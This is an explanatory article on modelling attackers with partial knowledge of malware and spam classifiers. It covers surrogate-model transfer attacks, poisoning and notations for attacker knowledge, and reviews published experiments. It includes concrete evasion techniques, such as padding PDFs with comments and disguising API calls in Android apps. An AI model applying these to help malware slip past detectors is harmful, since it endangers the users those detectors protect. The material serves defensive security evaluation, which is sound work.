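# Limited-Knowledge Attacks on Classifiers: How to Model an Attacker Whose Features or Training Data Differ from the Defender's

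## What a limited-knowledge attack is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malicious and harmless ones. A limited-knowledge attack is an attempt to mislead a classifier by someone who knows less about it than its owner does. The attacker may not know which properties of an input the classifier measures, which examples the owner trained it on, or the model's internal details. So the attacker builds a substitute classifier from whatever is available, develops an attack against it, and tries the same attack on the real classifier.

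Limited-knowledge attacks are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email's text could get it past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Defenders now run such attacks on their own systems before criminals do. In such a security evaluation, the evaluator must first decide what the simulated attacker knows.

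### A malware detector

A detector might sort PDF files into malicious and legitimate ones. A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, comments or pieces of JavaScript code, and keywords in the file mark what each object is. A small program first counts how often each keyword occurs. Each count is a feature, a measured property of the input, and the features together make up the feature set. The classifier then labels the file using only these counts.

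The training set is a collection of example files, each labeled malicious or legitimate. A learning algorithm uses these examples to set the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters. The trained classifier then computes a decision score for each new file, a number that is higher for files that resemble the malicious examples. The detector flags the file if its score reaches a threshold.

Suppose the detector starts each file's score at −1, adds 2 for each JavaScript object, subtracts 0.5 for each comment, and flags any file that scores zero or more. A malicious file with three JavaScript objects and no comments scores 5. If its author adds eleven comments, the score drops to −0.5 and the detector no longer flags the file, though its JavaScript still runs.

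In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) attacked detectors of this type that used about 100 keyword counts and training sets of 500 files. Research detectors have since grown. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building and testing malware classifiers that describes each file by 2,568 numbers, covering features such as its size, text strings, headers and digital signature. The training set holds 2,626,000 files, of which 52,000 are PDFs. The labels come from antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products detect it, and as benign if none does after a second scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. An outsider who wanted to copy a detector of that size would have a lot to reconstruct.

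### Evasion and poisoning

Adding comments to get under the threshold is evasion, which means changing an input at test time so that the classifier gets it wrong, without changing the classifier itself. The changes an attacker can make depend on the type of input. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so in their 2013 experiments Biggio, Corona and colleagues let keyword counts increase but never decrease. They also capped the number of additions, since every change takes the attacker some effort.

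Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker changes the training data so that the classifier trained on it makes errors. Malware detectors are exposed to this because defenders collect their examples from outside. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other external methods supply the labels. Such an attacker controls what goes into the training set but can't choose its label. An attacker may also want the classifier to block harmless input. In a 2008 attack that NIST recounts, researchers fed a spam filter spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block ordinary mail.

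Both kinds of attack work better when the attacker knows more about the classifier. For example, before deciding to add comments, the author of the malicious PDF had to know or guess that the detector counts them and that they lower the score.

### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the defender's feature set, training data, learning algorithm and trained parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the classifier's exact decision score for any file on their own computer. Researchers also call this the white-box setting.

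An attacker with limited knowledge (the gray-box setting) has some of these components and must approximate the rest. In the version Biggio and Roli treat as typical, the attacker knows the features and the type of algorithm, lacks the training data and the parameters, and can collect similar data elsewhere. Malware research has largely kept the assumption that the attacker knows the features. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the earlier studies it reviews gave the attacker's model the same features as the target, and usually a smaller training set, a different architecture or both. These studies therefore leave out an attacker whose features differ from the target's, which is harder to simulate.

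The zero-knowledge, or black-box, setting is the far end of the scale, where the attacker has no exact knowledge of any component. Biggio and Roli object to taking the name literally. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and so knows roughly what its training data looked like. The attacker also needs some idea of the features. For example, if a detector runs each file and records its behaviour, inserting code that never executes won't change the score.

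Researchers use the colour names inconsistently, which causes confusion when comparing results. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal or no knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an attacker who has the target's architecture, its training code and similar data, but lacks only the exact training set, the parameters and a few secrets. On Biggio and Roli's scale, this is a well-informed limited-knowledge attacker. A list of what the attacker has is more useful than a colour name, and researchers have a compact notation for writing one.

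### The attack in four steps

The basic limited-knowledge evasion attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker gathers surrogate data, meaning files of the same general kind as the defender's training set but from another source. The labels can come from the attacker's own judgement, from a third party, or from the target classifier if it gives answers.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on that data. This is the attacker's own model, so its parameters and scores are all open to inspection.
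3. The attacker crafts the attack on the surrogate, changing a malicious file until the surrogate's score is as low as the permitted changes allow.
4. The attacker submits the changed file to the target classifier. If the target gets it wrong too, the attack has transferred.

Step 3 asks for the lowest score the attacker can reach, and not merely one below the threshold. The toy detector shows why. Suppose the surrogate matches the target except that it takes off 0.8 for each comment where the target takes off 0.5. Seven added comments bring the malicious file from 5 down to −0.6 on the surrogate, which looks like success, but the target still gives it 1.5 and flags it. With twenty comments the surrogate's score is −11 and the target's is −5. The surrogate was just as wrong as before, and the attack worked anyway because it had left a margin. (A margin helps even with perfect knowledge: as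 Biggio and colleagues point out, a defender can stop files that only just cross the line by moving the threshold slightly.)

Their experiment followed the four steps. The surrogate data consisted of 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords to each malicious PDF. The researchers set the threshold so that the target wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then counted how many malicious ones it missed. An attacker with perfect knowledge could get nearly every malicious file past a linear detector, one that adds up weighted counts like the toy example, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attackers who had only the surrogate to work from did slightly worse.

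That is a striking result for 100 files, but the set-up favored the attacker. The surrogate data came from the same collection as the target's training data, the attacker knew the features and the type of algorithm, and the target supplied the labels. Using the target's labels made little difference, since the true labels gave similar results, but the other advantages may well have mattered.

A recent test on a production system found a much wider gap. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a neural network that Google uses in Gmail to identify the type of an attached file and route it to a specialised malware scanner. Misidentified malware can end up at the wrong scanner. When the attackers could change ten bytes of a file, they fooled Magika 90% of the time with full access to its parameters. They succeeded 35% of the time when they worked from a single surrogate, even though it had the same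 architecture and differed in its random starting point and the shuffling of its training data. They recovered most of the loss by training more surrogates and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once. Google has since deployed a defence against these attacks.

### Why evaluators test both

Biggio and Roli describe a perfect-knowledge test as a worst-case evaluation that gives empirical upper bounds on how far performance can fall. The bounds are empirical because they cover only the attack methods the evaluator tried, and a stronger method could exceed them. They are still useful, because a detector that withstands an attacker who can read its parameters should also withstand the same attack from an outsider.

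If a classifier fails a worst-case test, as it usually does, the defender still doesn't know how vulnerable it is in practice, because few attackers have the model's parameters. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, starts from the observation that access to the real target is limited in practice. A limited-knowledge test estimates what a plausible outsider could do. For the file router in Gmail, the two tests gave results of 35% and 90%. A defender needs both results to decide whether to keep a model private.

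What an outsider could plausibly know has to be argued case by case. When Nasr and colleagues began their work, the worst case was the realistic one for Gmail. It was running the same parameters that Google had released as open source, so anyone who downloaded the public version had perfect knowledge of the router.

The estimate also depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes the attacker has. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacker knowledge in this literature, reports that transfer attacks work nearly as well as white-box attacks when the attacker has the training data and knows how the defender trained the model, but much less well when the attacker lacks even data from the same distribution. Many published experiments give attacker and defender the same dataset and the same architecture. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) criticises this practice and finds, in tests on three image-recognition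 tasks, that mismatches between attacker and defender reduce the attack's success rate by a non-negligible amount. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to detectors of faked media, arguing that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution. A success rate from a limited-knowledge test is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the simulated attacker had.

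A low success rate needs even more careful interpretation, because a simulated attack can fail because it is weak, and a better one may succeed against the same classifier. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this robustness to the detector's nonlinear decision function. According to Biggio and Roli, an attack that followed the gradient of the score, the direction in which it changes fastest, then evaded nonlinear detectors too, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that their explanation had been wrong. In a milder example from the 2013 keyword experiments, neural networks looked much more robust than the other detectors until the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled each malicious file towards the legitimate ones.

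### Attacks that query the target

An attacker can also attack a classifier from outside without a surrogate, by sending the target one input after another and using the answers to adjust the next input. NIST divides these query attacks by what the target returns. Some use its confidence scores to estimate which changes help, while others use only the final label and search along the boundary between the classes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack.

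The success of a query attack depends on how many queries the target answers, while the success of a transfer attack depends on how well the attacker can rebuild the target without those answers. Opinions differ on which attacker is more realistic. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any ordinary user, while *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) says the same of the attacker who cannot query the classifier at all. The answer probably depends on the product. A public image-recognition service returns a label to anyone who pays, but a company's internal mail filter may return nothing.

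An attack can combine a surrogate with queries to the target. An attacker may use a modest number of queries to label the surrogate data, as in the 2013 experiments, and still rely on the surrogate for the attack. *REPLICANT* goes further by learning an evasion policy on a surrogate, then using that policy to choose what to modify and when to submit new samples to the target.

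## Stating what the attacker knows

Before running a limited-knowledge test, the evaluator has to describe the simulated attacker. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017, first published in 2014) proposed a standard description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A goal might be to get one particular malicious file past a detector, or as many as possible. Knowledge covers the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier, such as labels for files the attacker submits. Capability covers what the attacker can change, including which features and by how much.

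Evaluators should write this description before the experiment because it determines which files to train the surrogate on and which features to compute. Someone who makes these choices during the experiment can easily give the simulated attacker information that a real one wouldn't have. Biggio, Fumera and Roli also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that too much will stay secret.

### The (D, X, f) notation

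In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis, Melis and colleagues studied Drebin, a malware detector that checks each Android app for strings such as permissions, programming calls and web addresses. They wrote the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f), where D is the training data, X is the feature set, and f is the classifier, including its learning algorithm and trained parameters. A hat marks a part the attacker has only approximated, so D̂ is surrogate data and f̂ is a surrogate classifier.

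The notation gives three standard cases:

- Perfect knowledge is (D, X, f).
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data is (D̂, X, f̂). The attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm, collects similar data and trains a classifier on it.
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner is (D, X, f̂). The attacker has the features and the real training data but not the algorithm, and trains some other type of classifier on that data.

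In the surrogate-data case, f has a hat even though the attacker knows the algorithm, because training on different data produces different parameters. Biggio and Roli use a separate letter, w, for the parameters, so they write this case as (D̂, X, f, ŵ), with a hat on the parameters but not on the algorithm.

The surrogate-learner case has two definitions. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, define it as above, with an attacker who has the real training data. Biggio and Roli use the same name and abbreviation, LK-SL, for an attacker who lacks the data as well, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Both definitions date from the same year, and Biggio and Roli co-authored both papers, so a reader has to check whether D has a hat to tell which definition is meant. Both papers also use the term for attacks in which the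 attacker knows the algorithm but can't compute a good attack against it directly, and so attacks an easier model instead.

Some attackers do not use a surrogate classifier. In what Demontis and colleagues call a mimicry attack, written (D̂, X), the attacker compares how often each feature occurs in malicious and in harmless apps, then adds the features most typical of harmless ones.

The list feeds directly into the computation of the attack. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), which applies the notation to a detector for malicious Flash files, formulates evasion as

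x* = arg min f̂(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₁ ≤ k and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

Here x is the malicious file's list of feature values and x′ is a changed version. The attacker looks for the x′ with the lowest surrogate score, changing the values by no more than k in total and keeping each one between a lower and an upper bound. As with PDFs, the counts can only rise, so the lower bound is x itself. The surrogate f̂ represents what the attacker knows about the classifier f, while k and the bounds represent the attacker's capability.

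A hat doesn't show how good the approximation is. In the 2013 experiments by Biggio and colleagues, D̂ was 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data, but ten-year-old files from another country would also be written D̂. The hat also doesn't show where the labels came from. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), an attacker who can't query the target may use the true labels instead, but these can give a poor copy of the target unless the target is very accurate. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had listed feedback as a separate kind of knowledge, but the later notation omits it. An evaluator who uses the notation should also state the size, source and labelling of the surrogate data in words.

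The parts of the list also depend on each other more than the notation shows. Drebin builds its feature set from the strings it finds in a collection of apps. An attacker without those apps would probably miss some features, yet the limited-knowledge attacker in Demontis and colleagues' study has the exact X and only D̂, which is a little generous. The Flash detector's 4,724 code features don't have this problem, because they all come from Adobe's published list of system classes and methods and stay the same whatever the training data.

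### Eight scenarios from three letters

Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), used a coarser scheme. They rated the attacker's knowledge of the feature set (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C) as high or low, which gives eight combinations. Each scenario's name contains the letters of the components rated high, and O stands for low knowledge of all three.

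| Scenario | What the attacker can do | Closest case in the four-part notation |
|---|---|---|
| F | Imitate harmless files, or train any classifier on surrogate data | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| FT | Train a substitute on the real training data | (D, X, f̂, ŵ) |
| FC | Train the right type of classifier on surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| FTC | Reproduce the target offline | (D, X, f, w) |
| O, T, C, TC | Not tested | X̂ in place of X |

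The match with the notation is only approximate, because "high" need not mean complete. Šrndić and Laskov call knowledge high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, and they admit that there is no strict criterion. They rated the attacker's knowledge of the features as high for PDFrate, the online malware detector they attacked, although its developers had described only 135 of its 202 features.

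They left the four scenarios with low feature knowledge for future work. In those scenarios, an attacker would have to either deduce the features from the classifier's outputs or measure how those outputs respond to changes in the original files. They knew of no technique for either. The 2014 scheme therefore included an attacker with unknown features but did not show how to simulate one.

### The FAIL model

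Four years later, in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) built their scheme around that attacker. They argued that security companies tend to protect their classifiers by hiding features rather than algorithms, while published transfer experiments mostly varied the algorithm. A commercial malware detector might combine features anyone can compute, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score.

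FAIL stands for Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. For each dimension, the evaluator answers a few questions about the particular application.

| Dimension | What it records | Questions for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The features the attacker can read | Which features could the defender hide? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
| Algorithms | The learning algorithm the attacker uses | Does the attacker know the general type? Are the training procedure and the parameters secret? |
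| Instances | The labeled examples the attacker has | Does the attacker have all of the training set, or part of it? Are the attacker's examples enough to train a robust classifier? |
| Leverage | The features the attacker can modify | Which features can the attacker change? What else changes as a result? |

The question about exact values covers a case that a list of known features would miss. A defender can publish the features but round their values before classification, so the attacker knows which features the classifier uses but computes slightly wrong values for them. The question about robustness is also useful, because the number of files the attacker has doesn't show whether they are enough to train a decent surrogate.

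Suciu and colleagues also used the four dimensions to audit earlier studies. For each dimension, they asked whether a study had specified the attacker's limits and whether it had tested them. The answer could be yes, omitted or irrelevant. For example, Carlini and colleagues specified that the attacker in their evasion attack knew the model and its parameters. The training examples were irrelevant because the attack didn't use them, but the study omitted any discussion of the features. Separating "omitted" from "irrelevant" is useful when writing an attacker statement because an omission usually hides an assumption.

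### Readable and writable features

A feature is readable if the attacker can compute its value and writable if the attacker can change it. Šrndić and Laskov put both abilities under F. Suciu and colleagues list readable features under F and writable features under L, and the two lists can differ.

There are many features an attacker can read but not change. One of the systems Suciu and colleagues studied uses tweets and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can look up a vulnerability's severity score but can't edit the database. The attacker can post tweets to raise the count of chosen words, but this also raises the total number of tweets.

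An attacker may also be able to change a feature without knowing that the classifier uses it. Suciu and colleagues mention rare words as features that a defender may derive from private training data. A spammer wouldn't know which rare words the filter counts, but could put any word into the email. In PDFrate, features also depend on one another. According to Šrndić and Laskov, changing the author's name in a PDF alters the length of that field, then the file size, and then the relative position of unrelated objects. An attacker who edits the name therefore changes the position features, even without knowing they exist.

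An extension of the toy PDF detector, which subtracts 0.5 for each comment, shows why the two abilities need separate entries. The detector's owner adds a secret feature that gives 4 points to any file from a server with a bad reputation, which raises the malicious file's score from 5 to 9. An attacker who doesn't know about the feature adds eleven comments, expecting a score of −0.5, and gets 3.5. An attacker who does know adds nineteen comments and gets through with −0.5. But neither attacker can change the server's reputation, so if the file has room for only fifteen comments, the score can't fall below 1.5 and knowing about the feature doesn't help.

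Whether a feature is writable is rarely a yes-or-no question. Demontis and colleagues let one simulated attacker add any Drebin feature, because an app still works if it requests an extra permission or contains code that never runs. A stronger attacker could also remove features found in the app's code, but neither could remove permissions, which the app needs. An attacker can remove a suspicious programming call by encrypting it, but the decryption may require new calls that make the app look more suspicious. FAIL's question about side effects is meant for cases like this.

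### Colour names and the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by NIST, is the most recent of these schemes and the least detailed about what the attacker knows. It sorts attackers only into white-box, gray-box and black-box, and assumes that a white-box attacker also knows about any defences. It gives examples of gray-box attackers, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and refers readers to FAIL for a way to classify them. According to the taxonomy, knowledge of the features matters particularly in fields such as cybersecurity, where a separate program extracts them before training.

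NIST divides capabilities more finely than knowledge. It distinguishes control over the training data, the labels, the model, the source code and the test inputs, as well as the ability to send queries. However, it doesn't divide control over test inputs into features that the attacker can and can't change.

These sources also use the colour names differently. One of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* calls this perfect knowledge. An evasion attacker doesn't need the training data, since the parameters are enough to compute every score. A poisoning attacker would be hindered without it, because predicting the effect of a poisoned file means retraining the classifier with that file included. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* uses "black-box"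 for an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm, whom Biggio and Roli would call gray-box. Suciu and colleagues found one black-box attacker in the literature who knew the full feature representation and another who had only the raw data. Their own paper uses "black-box" for the case in which information about the algorithm is public, presumably by mistake.

### A completed attacker statement

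A hypothetical malware detector illustrates how the schemes compare. A security company trains a linear classifier on a public collection of labeled Android apps. For each app, it extracts the permissions and programming calls that Drebin uses. It adds two secret scores from its own records: how many of its customers have installed the app, and how long the app's developer has been publishing. A statement of what a plausible attacker knows might read as follows.

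- Goal: to get one particular malicious app past the detector at test time.
- Training data: the attacker has every app in the public collection and its label.
- Features: the attacker can compute the permissions and calls, and doesn't know that the two secret scores exist.
- Algorithm: the attacker knows that the classifier is linear, but not its training settings or parameters.
- Feedback: none. The attacker submits only the finished app.
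- Possible changes: the attacker can add permissions and calls and can hide some calls, but can't remove permissions. The attacker can't control the number of installations, but may publish through an old developer account and so change the second secret score unknowingly.

| Scheme | Entry for this attacker | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| (D, X, f) | (D, X̂, f̂) | Which features are missing, and that the attacker knows the type of algorithm |
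| (D, X, f, w) | (D, X̂, f, ŵ) | Which features are missing, and which ones the attacker can change |
| Eight scenarios | TC or FTC | Everything except three ratings |
| FAIL | F: all but two scores; A: linear, settings and parameters secret; I: all apps and labels; L: additions, some removals, developer's age indirectly | The goal and the feedback, which need separate entries |
| NIST | Gray-box, with control over test inputs and no queries | Which part of the system the attacker lacks |

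Which of the eight scenarios applies depends on how much the two secret scores affect the classifier's decisions. If permissions and calls decide most cases, the attacker's feature knowledge is high and the scenario is FTC, in which the attacker knows the most. If the two scores decide most cases, the same attacker falls under TC, one of the scenarios that Šrndić and Laskov did not test. The evaluator would have to measure how much the secret features matter before choosing a scenario.

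Even the plain D in the notation needs a qualification. Demontis and colleagues define the training data as labeled feature vectors, the lists of numbers that the classifier takes as input. This attacker has all the apps but can't compute the two secret numbers for any of them, so every vector in the attacker's training data is incomplete, even when all the files are public.

Neither of the named limited-knowledge cases fits this attacker, because surrogate-data and surrogate-learner attackers both know X exactly. "Gray-box" fits, but it would also fit an attacker who knew all the features and had only 100 apps. An evaluator would simulate that second attacker by training the surrogate on fewer apps. To simulate the attacker in the statement, the evaluator has to train the surrogate on all the apps but with fewer features.

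## Simulating an attacker with different features

When the attacker and defender use the same features, as in the experiments by Biggio and colleagues and by Demontis and colleagues, both can use one feature extractor, the program that computes a file's features. When their features differ, the experiment needs two extractors and runs as follows.

1. The evaluator writes one extractor for the defender, which computes the feature set X, and another for the attacker, which computes X̂.
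2. The evaluator trains the target on X and the surrogate on X̂.
3. The evaluator looks for changes that fool the surrogate and makes them to the malicious file itself.
4. The defender's extractor measures the changed file from scratch, and the target classifies it.

Step 4 is necessary for PDFs because an edit to the author's name can change features the attacker doesn't know about. Changing one pixel doesn't alter another, so a simulation that uses pixels as features can skip step 4 and edit the known values in the defender's vector, leaving the hidden ones as they were.

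### Controls and random draws

To measure how much missing features hinder the attacker, the evaluator should hold everything else fixed: the training files, the learning algorithm, the number of permitted changes and the malicious files under test. If the attacker is also assumed to have different data or a different algorithm, the experiment needs a control surrogate that uses the attacker's data and algorithm but all of the defender's features.

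An experiment on Windows malware shows how misleading the results could be without a comparison attacker who has all the target's features. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021) gave its attacker the target's features and the exact steps for preparing them. The surrogate was a decision tree, which classifies a file by a series of yes-or-no questions, while the target was a neural network trained on other files. The attack got 52.18% of the malware past the surrogate, but only 8.78% of those files also got past the target. Random changes achieved 5.26%. If the attacker had also lacked some features, readers could easily have blamed the missing features for a failure that had other causes.

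Comparing two attackers isolates the effect of their features only if they differ in nothing else. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such compared two attackers on detectors that switch between several models. One attacker had the training data and knew how the detector represented its features. The other knew only what kind of feature extraction the detector used, and queried the detector to label a small dataset. Because these attackers also differ in their data and their use of queries, a gap between their success rates can't be attributed to features alone.

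Some ways of changing the attacker's features are random, and there is no set rule for how many draws to average. *REPLICANT* repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, each with new training splits and a new test set, and reported 95% confidence intervals. Ten draws is a reasonable start. If success rates vary between draws with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 12/√10, or about 3.8 points. Forty draws would halve that. The table gives a suggested design for each method.

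| Method | Situation it imitates | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Hide named features | The defender keeps particular measurements secret | One fixed feature set, with training repeated on about ten seeds |
| Give a random subset | The attacker knows part of the feature set, and the evaluator can't say which part | Ten or more subsets |
| Swap some features for others | The attacker relies on an outdated or mistaken description | Ten or more swaps |
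| Reorder the features | The attacker knows the features but not their positions in the vector | A few, as a check on the code |
| Guess the features | The attacker works from published research on similar detectors | Several different guesses, with training repeated for each |
| Blur the values | The defender rounds values, or the attacker measures them slightly differently | One per rounding step, or ten or more for random noise |

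### Hiding named features

If the evaluator knows which features the defender would keep secret, such as a reputation score, the simplest way to simulate the attacker is to delete those features from the attacker's extractor and leave the rest unchanged.

Suciu and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees fewer features than the defender, using MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They removed a border 3 or 6 pixels wide from the attacker's images, to imitate someone attacking a self-driving car without knowing how wide a view its camera has. The attacker trained a network on the cropped images and altered pixels inside the crop. The researchers then restored the border and gave the whole image to the target. In the two experiments, the attacks succeeded 67% and 86% of the time on the attacker's own network, but only 3% and 7% on the target.

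It's unclear which result belongs to which frame. According to the paper, the crops removed 32% and 62% of the pixels. But removing a 6-pixel frame leaves 33% of the image and removing a 3-pixel frame leaves 62%, so the paper's figures look like the shares that remained. If so, the attacker with more pixels did better, as expected.

Suciu and colleagues conclude that evasion attacks are very sensitive to missing features. Their attacker with full access to the target succeeded 80% of the time. However, another attacker, who had every pixel and trained a network with one layer fewer than the target's, succeeded only 10% of the time. This isn't a perfect control, but it suggests that much of the drop from 80% came from attacking a separate network, and a smaller part from the missing pixels.

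Cropping prevented the attacker from altering the hidden pixels as well as reading them, so the evaluator has to check which restriction reduced the attacker's success. Suciu and colleagues tested attackers who could read the whole image but alter only part of it. Success fell sharply when that part was small, but they report no reduction when it was 62% of the image. For the narrow frame, success probably fell because the attacker could not read the missing pixels.

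### Giving the attacker a random subset

The evaluator often doesn't know which features will stay secret, so they can draw several random subsets of features for the attacker to know, all the same size, and average the results.

Drawing the attacker's features one at a time can make secrecy look useless, because many features are near-copies of others and an attacker who loses one will usually keep a similar one. It's better to draw whole groups of related features. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) does this for a different purpose, to train a more robust detector of Windows malware. It divides 2,381 features into about 48 groups of about 50 correlated features, and sets a random 20% of the groups (roughly ten) to zero in extra copies of the files that a first classifier had flagged as malicious. An evaluator could use the same procedure to choose which features the simulated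 attacker can read.

The spread of the results matters as much as the average. If one feature decides most cases and the attacker receives a random half of the features, about half the draws will include that feature. The attack may then work well in some runs and hardly at all in others, and the average will describe neither. Hiding features at random also gives the attacker an easier task than a real defender would, because a defender who could keep only some features secret would presumably choose the most informative ones.

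### Shuffled feature sets

The term "shuffled feature set" has no settled meaning, and researchers often use "shuffling" to mean something else. In the attack on Google's file router, the surrogate's training data was shuffled differently from the target's, which changes the order of the files but not the features. One method for detecting tampered images shuffles patches of the picture. An evaluator who reports a shuffled feature set should state which operation was used, because drawing, swapping and reordering have different effects.

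Swapping replaces some of the defender's features with an equal number that the defender's classifier doesn't use. Keeping the number constant separates the effect of having the wrong features from the effect of having fewer. The replacements should be of a similar kind, for example one permission for another, and the evaluator should report how many features they swapped.

Reordering keeps every feature but changes its position in the vector. With most algorithms this costs the attacker nothing. Let P be the matrix that reorders a vector x into Px. If the target's score is w·x, where w is its list of weights, a surrogate trained on reordered vectors can learn the weights Pw, and

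(Pw)·(Px) = w·x.

Reordering the surrogate's features doesn't change the score it gives each file. The attacker then changes the file itself, and the defender's own extractor puts the values in the right order. Reordering would matter if the attacker copied someone else's weights without knowing their order, or if the algorithm depended on which features are neighbours, as image networks do. For other algorithms, a large drop in the attack's success after reordering suggests a bug in the experiment.

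Before the attack begins, the evaluator can also shuffle one secret feature's values among the test files and measure how much the target's accuracy drops. If accuracy barely changes, the target hardly relies on that feature, or has others that carry the same information. This helps the evaluator decide whether an attacker without the secret features should count as having high or low feature knowledge.

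### Guessing the features: eight attackers against Drebin

A real attacker without a list of the features would probably guess them. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) notes that manipulating features usually takes good knowledge of what the target measures. But the attacker rarely starts with no knowledge, since even Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker has some idea of the kind of features involved.

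In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017) tested guessing on their own copy of the Android detector Drebin, which uses a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM). They simulated eight attackers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data (D), the features (F) and the algorithm (A). Attacker DFA knows all three, and attacker NONE knows none of them.

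Every attacker followed the same plan. They trained a surrogate, used it to rank the features of a malicious app, removed the most incriminating ones and added the features most typical of harmless apps. Where a component was unknown, the attacker used a substitute:

- For the training data, 3,862 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,788 malicious apps.
- For the algorithm, usually logistic regression, another linear method. It reached 99.1% accuracy on Drebin's data, the closest match to the SVM's 99.2%.
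- For the features, permissions and API calls, the calls an app makes to Android's built-in functions. Many earlier detectors had used permissions, and a recent one had used API calls.

The target apps were 1,010 malicious apps that the copy of Drebin detected, so the copy's detection rate started at 100%. The researchers then replaced the SVM with other algorithms, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

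| What the attacker knows | Attackers | Lowest detection rate, linear SVM | Effect on the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and features | DFA, DF | 0% | The largest drops |
| Features only | FA, F | 0% | Smaller drops |
| Data only | DA, D | 0% | Almost none |
| Neither | A, NONE | 12% | Almost none for A; 78% at the lowest for NONE |

An attacker who had the real training data but guessed the features reduced the linear SVM's detection rate to zero. The blind attacker still got 88% of the apps past it. Both attacks took fewer than 25 changes per app. Knowing the algorithm made little difference, as long as the surrogate was also linear.

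Guessing the features weakens the attack when the attacker can only remove features. In that setting, attacker D, who has the real data but guessed features, could lower detection only to 55%, while attackers FA and F, who have the real features but substitute data, got it below 30%. So having the right features helped more than having the right data when the attack depended on finding what made an app look malicious.

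The random forest hardly degraded when the features were unknown, but its resistance to attack is less valuable because it misses so much malware. When the researchers compared algorithms, it detected only 4% of the malware in Drebin's original data and 50% in a balanced dataset. Other nonlinear classifiers were less robust. The blind attacker brought a neural network's detection rate down to 23%, and did better against it than attacker F, who knew the real features. Abaid and colleagues call this behaviour unpredictable and suggest that a real attacker might have to try several sets of features.

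### How blind was the blind attacker?

The 12% figure depends on an unusually lucky guess by the attacker, who chose permissions and API calls. Both are among the six categories of features that Drebin uses. The other four are app components, hardware, network addresses, and intents (messages that an app declares it can respond to). Abaid and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might have completely different features, but explain that Drebin extracts so many that they couldn't find a set outside it. Their blind attacker is therefore closer to one who knows two of the defender's six categories.

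The substitute data was also close to the original. All 1,788 malicious apps came from Drebin's own collection, although the researchers removed them from the target's training set. An outsider would have had to find malware elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would have weakened the attack.

Most of the attacks also changed only the apps' feature vectors, turning ones to zeros and zeros to ones, because editing 1,010 apps by hand would have taken too long. To keep some tests fairly realistic, the researchers allowed removals only for API calls, components and network addresses, which a programmer can disguise. They also modified one real app, a variant of the DroidKungFu malware, by renaming one component and encoding suspicious calls so that the app decoded them only while running. These changes hid 15 features and got the app past their copy of Drebin.

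That demonstration shows that a programmer can make the edits, but it isn't a blind attack. The researchers removed features one at a time until the classifier's output changed, and the renamed component belongs to a category outside the blind attacker's guess. A stricter test would use several guesses, include some features the target doesn't use, and run the real extractor on every modified app.

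### Android detectors with different feature sets

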